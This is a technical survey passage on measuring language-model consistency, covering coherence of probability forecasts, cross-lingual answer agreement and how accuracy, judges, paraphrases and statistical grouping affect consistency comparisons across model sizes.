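Their second, "frequentist" measure divides the violation by the random error expected from a forecaster who estimates each probability by sampling. Andrews and Sarkar instead keep prices fixed and limit the total bet to one unit. Their profit equals the smallest amount d for which the forecast can be made coherent without changing any single probability by more than d.

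| Measure | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.89 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the sum from 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Squared distance to coherence | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Profit with adjusting prices | 0.043 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Frequentist measure | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Profit with fixed prices | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last two forecasts are equally incoherent by three of the measures, but the profit with adjusting prices is more than five times as large for the last one because that measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Whether a forecast counts as a violation also depends on the threshold. The first forecast falls just short of Fluri and colleagues' threshold for a strong violation, but its profit is about four times Paleka and Sudhir's threshold of 0.01.

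### Incoherence and forecasting accuracy

Paleka and Sudhir compared consistency violations with Brier scores for a range of forecasters, using questions taken from prediction markets or generated from news articles. They left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, the score from giving every event a 50% probability, because including them would have unfairly strengthened the correlation. The table shows correlations for the arbitrage measure. A positive value means more incoherent forecasters tended to have larger errors.

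| Check | Does 50% to everything pass? | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, two events | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability, three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A or B" from A and "B but not A" | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| "A and B" within its limits | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
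| "A and B" with "A or B" | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| "A or B" within its limits | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All checks | No | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A forecaster that always answers 50% fails three of the checks. These three had the highest correlations on news questions, and two of them had the highest on market questions. This suggests that checks are more informative when a forecaster cannot pass them just by being cautious, although the study tested few forecasters.

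General ability explains part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy. Error rates on MMLU correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The correlations were only slightly higher for the combined arbitrage measure, at 0.62 and 0.49, but reached 0.85 and 0.66 for the combined frequentist measure.

Paleka and Sudhir made GPT-4o mini's forecasts more coherent by adjusting them using its answers to related questions. This reduced violations on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably reduce violations on other checks or improve accuracy on the original questions. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a lower total error over the related questions but not a lower error on the original one.

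Training for accuracy had mixed effects on coherence in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). After Qwen3-8B was trained on forecasting questions, its arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 67% on implication, but rose by 46% on negation. Negation violations may have risen because the trained model gave fewer answers near 50%, and a forecaster that answers 50% to both a question and its negation always passes that check.

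Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's return the next day, and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings by guaranteed profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

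Some of that correlation may follow from how the Brier score is calculated, because incoherence adds to squared error. A set of 14 forecasts with a profit of 0.199 has a squared distance from coherence of between 0.003 and 0.04 per event. The best and worst models' Brier scores differed by 0.019, so incoherence alone could account for much of that difference. Comparing Brier scores after subtracting each model's squared distance would show whether the more coherent models also have less remaining error.

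Measured incoherence also depends on how the questions are asked. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it answered all 14 questions in one prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on the checks for mutually exclusive outcomes and for chains of implications. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using the size of the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training, but a model could reduce that penalty by becoming dogmatic instead of better informed.

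### Consistency in rating critiques

Some questions, such as those in philosophy, may never have an agreed answer key. In a blog post shared on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld reports testing whether consistency could help train models on such questions. Models rated critiques of arguments on a scale from 0 to 1 and then rated 398 critiques that differed only in wording. Oesterheld compared each model's consistency with how well its ratings ranked critiques that people had already assessed.

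The measure starts with the squared difference between a model's average ratings of two versions of a critique. With few samples, chance alone makes this difference too large, so Oesterheld subtracts the expected sampling error.

A model can get a nearly perfect result on this measure by giving every critique almost the same rating. Oesterheld therefore divides the squared difference by the variance of the model's ratings over the whole set. If a model compresses its ratings into a tenth of their former range, the squared difference and the variance both shrink by a factor of 100, so the score stays the same. Oesterheld acknowledges that a model can still improve its score by giving many ratings of 0 and 1, which raises the variance without making it any harder to be consistent.

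Across 32 models, inconsistency and ranking error had a correlation of 0.38. Including one extremely inconsistent model reduced this to 0.19, which was not statistically significant, though the rank correlation barely changed (0.36 and 0.35). GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

In a second experiment, Oesterheld varied the prompt and temperature but kept the model fixed, which removes differences in general ability between models. Across 116 combinations of prompt and temperature for GPT-5 Nano, the correlation between consistency and how well the model ranked critiques was 0.24. Across 105 combinations for Claude 3 Haiku, it was only 0.03. The evidence that greater consistency goes with better judgement is therefore weak, and choosing a prompt for its consistency would be an unreliable way to improve a model's ratings.

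## Comparing two models or methods fairly

Two systems rarely have the same accuracy, so a fair comparison requires estimating how consistent one would be if it were as accurate as the other. Diskind and colleagues attempted this while testing whether language models recall facts better when they work through another language. Their calculation is short, but it adjusts for joint correctness, which differs slightly from accuracy.

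### Adjusting for joint correctness

Diskind and colleagues asked about 18,000 factual questions covering 2,000 entities in up to 13 languages. In the baseline method, the model answered directly in the language of the question. The other methods were:

- own-language reasoning, in which the model reasoned in the language of the question before answering
- a single-path method, in which the model chose a language, answered in it and translated the answer back
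- a multi-path method, in which the model answered separately through each of 13 languages and the answers were then combined, for example by majority vote

A language model judged whether each answer was correct and whether answers in two languages matched. The researchers then compared the methods in four steps:

1. Sort each method's pairs of answers into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong.
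2. Find the share of the baseline's pairs that match in each group.
3. Multiply each of these rates by the new method's share of pairs in that group, and add up the results. The total is the consistency to expect if the new method changes only the number of pairs in each group.
4. Subtract the expected consistency from the new method's actual consistency.

| Baseline | New method | Baseline consistency | Expected | Actual | Gain beyond expectation |
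|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Own-language reasoning | 49.8% | 56.8% | 58.5% | 1.7 points |
| Direct answer | Single-path | 49.8% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 4.3 points |
| Direct answer | Multi-path | 49.8% | 68.1% | 74.1% | 6.0 points |
| Own-language reasoning | Single-path | 58.5% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 2.9 points |
| Own-language reasoning | Multi-path | 58.5% | 69.6% | 74.1% | 4.5 points |

The multi-path method raised consistency by 24.3 points over direct answers. The new mix of pairs accounts for 18.3 of those points but does not explain the other 6.0.

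For model S, pairs with two right answers always match, pairs with one right answer never do, and 40% of pairs with two wrong answers match. Of model L's 100 pairs, 84 have two right answers, 12 have one and 4 have none. If these pairs matched at S's rates, L's consistency would be 84 + 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 85.6%. Its actual consistency is 85%, so the difference in how many pairs fall into each group explains all of L's 35-point lead.

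The size of the remainder depends on which model serves as the baseline. Applying L's rates to S's mix gives an expected score of 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 42.5% for S, which is 7.5 points below its actual score of 50%. Applying S's rates to L's mix puts L only 0.6 points below expectation. Both gaps come from the same difference in match rates, 40% for S and 25% for L, but S has 50 pairs with two wrong answers and L has only 4. Researchers should report the calculation in both directions.

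### Testing the remainder

Diskind and colleagues used two tests to check whether the remaining gain could be due to chance. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test checks for a consistent difference in proportions across several two-by-two tables, as LibreTexts' *Cochran Mantel Haenszel Test* explains. Here each group of pairs has its own table, with the two methods as rows and matching and non-matching pairs as columns. For each table, the test calculates how many of the new method's pairs would match if both methods had the same match rate. It then adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers and compares the total with the variation that chance would produce.

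For S and L, only the table for two wrong answers matters, because the match rates in the other groups are fixed at 100% and zero. In total, 21 of the 54 pairs with two wrong answers match. If S and L had the same match rate, L's four pairs would include 4 × 21/54 = 1.6 matches on average, and they include one. A difference at least this large would arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.56). Even three matches out of four would not have been significant, so the test has almost no power to detect a difference between S and L.

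The logistic regression estimates the size of the effect. It models the odds of a match, meaning the chance of a match divided by the chance of no match:

log(odds of a match) = b0 + b1 × (one right) + b2 × (both right) + b3 × (new method)

Each term in brackets is 1 if it applies to the pair and 0 otherwise. Within every group, the new method multiplies the odds of a match by e^b3. For multi-path against direct answers, b3 was 0.89, so the odds were 2.4 times as high. A pair with a 50% chance of matching under the baseline would have a 71% chance under the multi-path method. For the single-path method, b3 was 0.66, which would raise a 50% chance to 66%. For L compared with S, the odds ratio is 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to about 5.

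Both tests gave p-values below 0.001 for all five comparisons in the study. However, the tests work best when the method has a similar effect in every group. If the method makes matches more common in one group and less common in another, the effects can cancel out, so the results should include the match rate for each group.

The 6-point gain does not isolate the effect of changing language. The models ran at their default settings, so some of the baseline's inconsistency was random, and combining 13 answers removes much of that randomness in any language. The multi-path method also sends the English and Japanese versions of a question through the same 13 languages, which makes their final answers more alike. A vote over 13 answers in the question's own language would be a better control. Diskind and colleagues included this control in their accuracy results but not in their consistency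 comparisons. Its accuracy was 61.2%, against 72.3% for a vote across languages. The 2.9-point gain of the single-path method over own-language reasoning is better evidence of the effect of changing language, because both methods make a single attempt.

### Consistency hidden in the mix of pairs

Joint correctness depends on a model's accuracy and on whether it gets the same questions right in both wordings. Suppose two models are both 60% accurate on 100 questions, each asked in two wordings. When either model gets both wordings of a question wrong, its two answers match 40% of the time.

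| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Raw consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 76% |
| Erratic model | 40 | 40 | 20 | 48% |

Applying the erratic model's match rates to the steady model's mix gives a predicted rate of exactly 76%. The calculation therefore shows no gain beyond joint correctness, even though the steady model is 28 points more consistent at the same accuracy.

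The same problem could affect the cross-lingual results. Direct answers were right 66.5% of the time in English and 39.3% in Japanese. If both languages covered the same facts, at least 27% of English–Japanese pairs had exactly one right answer and so had to disagree. With a vote across languages, accuracy was 74.1% in English and 72.1% in Japanese, so far fewer pairs had to disagree. In the calculation, this improvement counts as a change in the mix of pairs, so the result may understate how much the method improved consistency.

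Adding a step that predicts the mix from accuracy solves this. A model with L's accuracy of 90% and S's kappa on correctness of 0.58 would get both wordings right on 86.25% of questions, one right on 7.5% and both wrong on 6.25%. If its two wrong answers matched 40% of the time, as S's do, its raw consistency would be 86.25% + 2.5% = 88.75%.

| Step | Raw consistency | Change |
|---|---|---|
| S as observed | 50% | |
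| Change accuracy to L's | 88.75% | +38.75 points |
| Change the mix of pairs to L's | 85.6% | −3.15 points |
| Change the match rate of wrong answers to L's | 85% | −0.6 points |

Accuracy alone would have given L a larger lead than it has. L loses about 3 points because its right answers overlap less than S's would at the same accuracy, and another 0.6 points because its wrong answers match less often. This version assumes that kappa would not change with accuracy, which is doubtful if the questions vary in difficulty or if accuracy differs between wordings.

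### Groups that differ in difficulty

A new method changes which questions fall into each group, so comparing two methods within a group compares them on different questions. Social scientists call the resulting distortion post-treatment bias. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) gives the example of a class that encourages students to vote. Among students with little interest in politics after the class, those who took it may vote less than those who didn't, because the class has already made the more persuadable students interested and so removed them from the comparison. The bias can go in either direction and be of any size.

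Suppose a baseline gets both wordings wrong on 100 questions. On 50 of them it guesses, and its two answers match 20% of the time. On the other 50 it has a misconception, and its two answers match 80% of the time, so its overall match rate is 50%. If a new method corrects 40 of the guesses, 10 guesses and 50 misconceptions remain, and the match rate is (2 + 40)/60 = 70%. The rate rises by 20 points although no remaining wrong answer has become more stable. If the method instead corrects 40 of the misconceptions, the rate falls to (10 + 8)/60 = 30%. If pairs with two wrong answers made up a fifth of the new method's pairs, the 20-point rise would add 4 points to its apparent gain, nearly as much as the single-path method's 4.3.

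As with other conditional scores, researchers can compare the two methods on the questions that both get wrong, or within groups of questions of similar difficulty. In this example, the first approach removes the difference between the methods.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* shows how much difficulty can matter. It ran four agents ten times on each of 200 questions, and counted an agent as consistent on a question if it used at most two different sequences of actions and inconsistent if it used four or more. The table shows how much more accurate each agent was when it was consistent. The last column gives the correlation between the number of different sequences and accuracy, adjusted for difficulty. A negative value means that consistency went with accuracy.

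| Model | Gap on all questions | Gap on easy questions | Adjusted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 points | 16.5 points | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 points | 6.8 points | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 points | −0.5 points | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 points | 11.2 points | −0.16 |

Difficulty seems to explain much of the link between consistency and accuracy, because agents are more consistent and more accurate on easy questions. No measurable link remains for Claude after adjusting for difficulty, but it answered more than 90% of the easy questions correctly, which left little room for a difference in accuracy. The adjustment may also remove too much of the link, since the study estimated difficulty from the accuracy of the same four agents.

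Human difficulty labels are not a reliable substitute for difficulty estimates based on other AI models' results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, estimated the difficulty of science questions from the results of 22 AI models. These estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST's statistical models can also separate inconsistency on individual questions from differences between questions. Average accuracy was about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but the AI models answered individual questions more consistently on the task about simple tables than on the one about logical fallacies.

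### Errors in judging whether answers match

Free-text answers need a judge to decide whether they match, and the judge's mistakes can look like a difference in consistency. When a question has only one correct answer, two right answers should always match, and a right answer should never match a wrong one. If this doesn't hold, either the judge has made mistakes or the question has more than one acceptable answer. A method could then score higher on consistency just by writing names in a more standard way, without changing any facts.

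Diskind and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's classifications by hand and found no mistakes. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is larger than the 1.7-point gain from own-language reasoning, although errors that affect both methods equally would partly cancel out.

Random judging errors also pull scores towards the middle. Suppose that a judge recognises 95% of matching pairs and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. S's score stays at 50%, while L's falls from 85% to 81.5%. Researchers who know the judge's error rates can reverse this:

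true match rate = (observed rate − false match rate)/(detection rate − false match rate)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of answers. That matters if, for example, a judge is worse at comparing names written in different scripts.

### Questions and answer options

If two models answer different questions, one may appear more consistent because its questions were easier. This can happen by accident when researchers drop questions that a model failed to answer. The gap in consistency may be partly due to this if it changes when researchers compare the models only on questions that both answered.

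Using the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between two models on each question and then averaging the differences. If the models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller's own example gives a reduction of a third, but the formula gives a half.)

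The number of answer options has to be the same too, because it changes the consistency expected by chance, mainly for weak models. If the gap between a weak and a strong model depends on the number of options, chance matches are a likely cause. When a test mixes questions with different numbers of options, researchers should calculate chance levels and results separately for each number.

### Temperature and reasoning settings

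*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* also tested its agents at different temperatures, with five runs on each of 20 questions. At temperature 0, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.0 different action sequences and GPT-5 averaged 1.4. At 0.7, the averages were 2.2 and 1.6, so Gemini 3 Pro was more consistent than GPT-5 at temperature 0 but less consistent at 0.7. For each of the four agents, accuracy differed by at most 2 points between the two temperatures.

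A setting may also have no effect. Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical action sequences in over 99% of runs at temperature 0.7, because the service did not apply the temperature unless the researchers also set another sampling parameter. Near-perfect repetition at a high temperature is therefore a reason to check the configuration.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise. If a model has a 55% chance of giving one answer and a 45% chance of giving another, two runs will agree about half the time. At temperature 0 it would always give the first answer, which hides how close the choice is. In practice, temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output either. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that output can still vary because of how a provider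 batches requests. The same model may also have different capabilities depending on the provider.

The guide recommends recording the provider, temperature and reasoning effort. It advises using the same scoring for every model, but allows different prompts and settings if the aim is to measure each model at its best. A consistency result obtained that way applies only to the model with those settings. Repeating the same question several times, with identical wording, shows how much of the disagreement between wordings is random. Each system needs the same number of runs, because some scores are biased when runs are few. Repeated runs also make accuracy estimates more reliable. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* simulated evaluations with one run per question, and 29.3% of them put the four agents in the wrong order.

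### Refusals, unreadable answers and wrong answer keys

Two refusals can count as a match, a mismatch or missing data. Suppose 10 of the 30 pairs in which S gave two different wrong answers were really pairs of refusals. S's raw consistency would be 60% if refusals matched each other, 50% if they didn't, and 50/90 = 56% if those pairs were left out. Answers that a program cannot read cause the same problem. If one model has many more of them, its consistency score may mostly reflect its formatting. Researchers should put refusals and unreadable answers in their own category and check whether counting them differently changes the ranking.

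An error in the answer key does not affect raw consistency, but it makes repeated right answers count as repeated mistakes. This matters most for accurate models. Both answers are wrong in four of L's pairs, and one of those pairs repeats the same mistake. If the key is wrong for that question, correcting it lowers L's agreement when both answers are wrong from 25% to zero. The best questions to check by hand are those on which several strong models give the same answer and the key marks it wrong.

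Overly strict marking can make consistent answers look less accurate than they are. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, about 30% of the answers marked as consistent errors on hard questions were correct but in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". With the original marking, three of the four agents were 4 to 6 points less accurate on hard questions when they were consistent than when they were inconsistent. With more lenient marking, all four were 9 to 16 points more accurate when they were consistent.

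### Paraphrases that change the meaning

If a paraphrase changes the correct answer, a model that understands both versions will appear inconsistent. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 paraphrase pairs. The checkers agreed that the meaning was the same more than 92% of the time on all four question sets, and more than 95% of the time on three. Models' answers were still unstable when the researchers used stricter filters for meaning.

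A few bad paraphrases can still distort a comparison with a very accurate model. If the two versions differed in meaning in 5% of pairs, and both models answered those versions correctly, those pairs would account for a third of L's 15% disagreement but only a tenth of S's 50%. When the most accurate models give inconsistent answers on the same pairs, the paraphrases may be wrong. Researchers can inspect those pairs and repeat the analysis without the doubtful ones.

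### Intervals that respect the grouping of variants

Five variants of a question give ten pairs of answers, but the pairs are not independent, because each answer appears in four of them and all ten depend on the same question. If the pairs for a question always either all matched or all failed to match, the true standard error would be √10, or about 3.2, times the one calculated by treating the pairs as independent.

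Miller measured this effect for accuracy. One benchmark has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while grouping the translations of each question gave 1.62. In a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole questions instead of single pairs, so that each draw keeps all of a question's variants and both systems' answers together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples this way because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also checks the procedure by comparing two samples from the same model, where a significant difference would point to a fault. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples any grouped answers in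 the same way and corrects for the number of comparisons, which matters when researchers rank many models.

The tests that Diskind and colleagues describe treat pairs as independent. Their data contain about nine answers per entity, which form 36 pairs. In the worst case, all the pairs for an entity would carry only as much information as one pair. With 2,000 entities, the standard error of a gain would then be at most about 1.6 points. The gains of 6.0 and 4.3 points over direct answers would still be significant, but the 1.7-point gain would not.

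Resampling questions does not capture errors from the choice of judge or prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in two applications that used language models as judges. On a safety test, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and adding questions would not reduce that part of the variance. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. On a multiple-choice test with an answer key, prompts explained only 2.7% of the variance. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find which source of error matters most.

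### What a report should state

- the number of questions, variants and answer options, and how many questions both systems answered
- each system's accuracy on each wording, and its counts of the four outcomes for pairs of answers
- the number of refusals and unreadable answers, and how the scores treat them
- the model version, provider, temperature, reasoning setting and number of runs, with the agreement between runs on identical text
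- how the researchers checked the paraphrases, the answer key and any judge
- the difference in consistency before and after adjusting for accuracy, with each system as the baseline in turn and an interval from resampling whole questions

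## How the choice of measure changes the trend with model size

A developer who tests a small and a large version of the same model could use the same answers to report that the larger version is more consistent or less consistent, depending on the measure.

### The scores of S and L side by side

| Question | Measure | S | L | Change from S to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often do the two answers match? | Raw consistency | 50% | 85% | Rises |
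| How often are both answers right? | All-correct consistency | 30% | 84% | Rises |
| How often does a right answer stay right after rewording? | Consistency given a right first answer | 75% | 93% | Rises |
| How often do two wrong answers match? | Agreement when both are wrong | 40% | 25% | Falls |
| Do errors fall on the same questions more often than accuracy implies? | Kappa on correctness | 0.58 | 0.33 | Falls |
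| Do answers match more often than accuracy implies? | Kappa on answers | 0.31 | 0.20 | Falls |
| How much of the error is variation? | Error-incoherence | 42% | 75% | Rises |
| Could random errors give as many fully correct bundles? | Relative consistency | Over 99% | Over 99% | Too close to the maximum to tell |

Someone who relies on the answers needs the first three rows. L contradicts itself on 15 questions out of 100 and S on 50, and the user benefits from the lower rate whatever its cause. The kappas are for someone who wants to know whether the larger model improved beyond accuracy. They favour S, but only weakly, because L made a mistake in only 16 of its 100 pairs. Error-incoherence rises because variation makes up a larger share of L's error than of S's, although L's answers vary much less.

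Published trends also depend on the measure. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones over repeated runs. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose on hard ones. Goel and colleagues found that different models' mistakes become more alike as accuracy rises.

### Paraphrased questions and the Qwen3 models

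Faghih and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions where the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across the paraphrases. A result is either right or wrong on the two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH-500), and can also be "not attempted" on the two factual tests (TruthfulQA and SimpleQA).

Averaged over the four tests, the mismatch rate fell from 18.0% for the smallest model to 9.7% for the largest, and Faghih and colleagues conclude that larger models are more consistent. Their tables also give the accuracies needed to calculate kappa:

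| Test | Mismatch, 0.6B | Mismatch, 32B | Kappa, 0.6B | Kappa, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 17.7% | 4.1% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 23.3% | 6.2% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 21.9% | 13.7% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.1% | 15.0% | 0.17 | 0.68 |

On GSM8K, accuracy on the original wording rose from 62.7% to 94.2%. If kappa had stayed at 0.63, this rise alone would have reduced the mismatch rate to 4.7%, so accuracy accounts for nearly all of the fall in mismatches. On TruthfulQA, the same calculation predicts a mismatch rate of 19.0% for the largest model. The actual rate was 5 points lower, which suggests that consistency improved more than accuracy alone would explain. MATH-500 has too few questions, about 130 to 150 per model, to show whether the same is true there.

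Mismatch shows the opposite trend on SimpleQA. The smallest model declined to answer 90% of the questions, so its results rarely changed. Its kappa was close to zero because two sets of mostly declined questions would agree about 89% of the time by chance. With its reasoning mode on, the model declined only 38% of the questions. Its mismatch rate tripled to 28.4%, but its kappa rose to 0.42.

Faulty paraphrases, which distort the results of accurate models most, may hide some of the improvement on GSM8K. Faghih and colleagues repeated the test using only paraphrases that a second, stronger AI judge also accepted. The largest model's mismatch rate fell from 4.1% to 2.9%, while the smallest model's rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. If accuracy on the original questions stayed about the same, kappa is about 0.6 for the smallest model and 0.75 for the largest. This is some evidence that the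 larger model's consistency improved by more than its accuracy predicts.

The GSM8K results also include how often two wordings gave different numbers, which allows a closer comparison with S and L. The figures below are estimates for pairs of wordings, excluding comparisons of a wording with itself. Kappa on answers assumes that two wrong numbers never match by chance.

| Measure on GSM8K | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B |
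|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all wordings | 58% | 89% |
| Raw consistency | 52% | 88% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 25% | About 60% |
| Kappa on correctness | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Kappa on answers | 0.28 | 0.41 |

Raw consistency rises by about as much as it does from S to L, but agreement on wrong answers also rises, whereas from S to L it falls. Rounding in the published figures leaves the 60% uncertain by about 20 points, though the three next-largest models also score between 55% and 66%. The larger models seem to make far fewer scattered mistakes but still make the repeated ones, some of which may be errors in the answer key. Kappa on correctness barely changes because it doesn't measure whether two wrong answers match.

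### Opposite correlations among small and large models

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six sets of four-option questions. They asked each question in its original wording and in five paraphrases, keeping the options in the same order. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it chose the same option all six times.

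The correlation between accuracy and consistency was −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and 0.79 among models with 16 to 150 billion. Plotted together, the results form a U shape, with high consistency at both the lowest and the highest accuracies.

Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but add that this does not explain why the models that repeat answers most are also the most often wrong. A simpler explanation may be that some models choose the same option number for every question, which would make them perfectly consistent and right about a quarter of the time. This would also explain why six of the small models in the accuracy table, from three-year-old BLOOM models to a version of Mistral Nemo, have almost identical scores on each test, such as about 22% on one, 25% on another and 23% on a third.

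A few models that always choose the first option can reverse the correlation between accuracy and consistency. If five models have accuracies of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% and consistencies of 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75%, the correlation is 1. Adding three such models, each with 25% accuracy and 100% consistency, changes it to −0.62, although consistency still rises with accuracy among the five models that respond to the questions.

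The group of large models contains no such cases. Those with known sizes averaged between 72% and 87% accuracy, and in this range accuracy strongly affects a score that requires six matching answers. If errors were independent, a model with 72% accuracy would get all six wordings right on 14% of questions (0.72⁶), and one with 87% accuracy would do so on 43% (0.87⁶). A positive correlation would therefore appear even if the models were equally stable.

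Differences between the tests may strengthen the correlation further. Each point in the analysis is one model on one test, so an easy test adds points with high accuracy and consistency, and a hard test adds points with less of both. The large models scored between 88% and 95% on SciQ, a set of science questions, but only 63% to 74% on RACE, a reading test on which consistency was also particularly low. Calculating the correlation within each test would remove this effect.

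The two correlations therefore do not show that increasing a model's size first makes it less stable and then more stable. Lunardi and colleagues published every model's answers, so other researchers could drop the models whose answers don't depend on the question and compare each remaining model with its chance level.

### Larger OPT models on TruthfulQA

Consistency and accuracy can also move in opposite directions within one family of models. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) tested Meta's OPT models on paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions. Earlier work had found that larger models were more likely to repeat these misconceptions. The models answered in free text, so the researchers used several automatic measures of whether two answers agreed. The table gives the results for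 answers generated without random sampling. Accuracy is scored by word overlap with reference answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement, paraphrase detector | Agreement, entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 40.0 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 |
| OPT-350M | 41.6 | 17.1 | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 36.5 | 30.6 | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| OPT-2.7B | 35.2 | 37.6 | 27.4 | 28.6 |

When a paraphrase detector judged whether answers agreed, consistency rose by 10 points from the smallest model to the largest. Accuracy fell by about 5 points, so higher accuracy cannot have caused the rise. Larger models may have learned popular falsehoods more firmly and repeated them under more wordings of a question. That would fit both trends, but the study did not check whether the repeated answers were popular falsehoods.

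The trend is much weaker under the other measures. Entailment, which tests whether one answer follows from the other, rose by only 1.3 points, and contradictions became slightly more common. Entailment correlated at 0.70 with human ratings, compared with only 0.52 for the paraphrase detector. The claim that larger OPT models were more consistent therefore depends mainly on the paraphrase detector, which matched human judgement less well.

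Raj and colleagues conclude that consistency and accuracy are unrelated, based on weak correlations within the answers of one model, OPT-2.7B. These correlations provide little evidence about differences between models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had the highest accuracy (59.0) and the highest consistency (62.2) in the study, although the researchers tested it on only 100 questions.

A follow-up with some of the same researchers, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, found that the decline in accuracy did not continue in larger models from other families. It also happens to include three models with nearly equal accuracy:

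| Model | Accuracy | Consistency, all answers | Consistency, accurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 43.3 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.2 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| text-davinci-003 (a GPT-3 model) | 42.1 | 53.9 | 60.4 |

Accuracy cannot explain a 50-point gap between equally accurate models. Size may not explain it either, because the last two models, unlike OPT-125M, had extra training on human feedback. Flan-T5 XL, which is much smaller than Llama 2 13B but was trained to follow instructions, scored 43.6 for consistency and only 27.9 for accuracy. These models also sampled their answers at random, so the scores include ordinary variation between runs.

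### A ranking measure across languages

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, designed a measure called RankC to be independent of accuracy. A model ranks the same candidate answers to a question in two languages, from most to least probable. For each position j, RankC finds the share of the top j candidates that the two lists have in common, written P@j. With N candidates, the score for the question is:

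RankC = sum over j from 1 to N of w_j × P@j

where w_j = e^(N − j)/(e^(N − 1) + e^(N − 2) + ... + e⁰)

The weights add up to 1 and fall quickly, so the top of the list matters most. For example, suppose a model is asked for the original language of *The Godfather*. It ranks the options Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish.

| Position | Shared candidates | P@j | Weight |
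|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | Italian | 1 | 0.67 |
| Top 2 | Italian | 1/2 | 0.24 |
| Top 3 | All three | 1 | 0.09 |

The score is 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88, although both first choices are wrong. A model can therefore have a high RankC without being accurate.

Qi and colleagues applied the measure to the BLOOM family of models in 17 languages, with about ten candidates per question:

| Model | Accuracy | RankC |
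|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 21.1% | 23.1% |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 22.9% | 23.9% |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| BLOOM-3B | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 27.8% | 26.3% |

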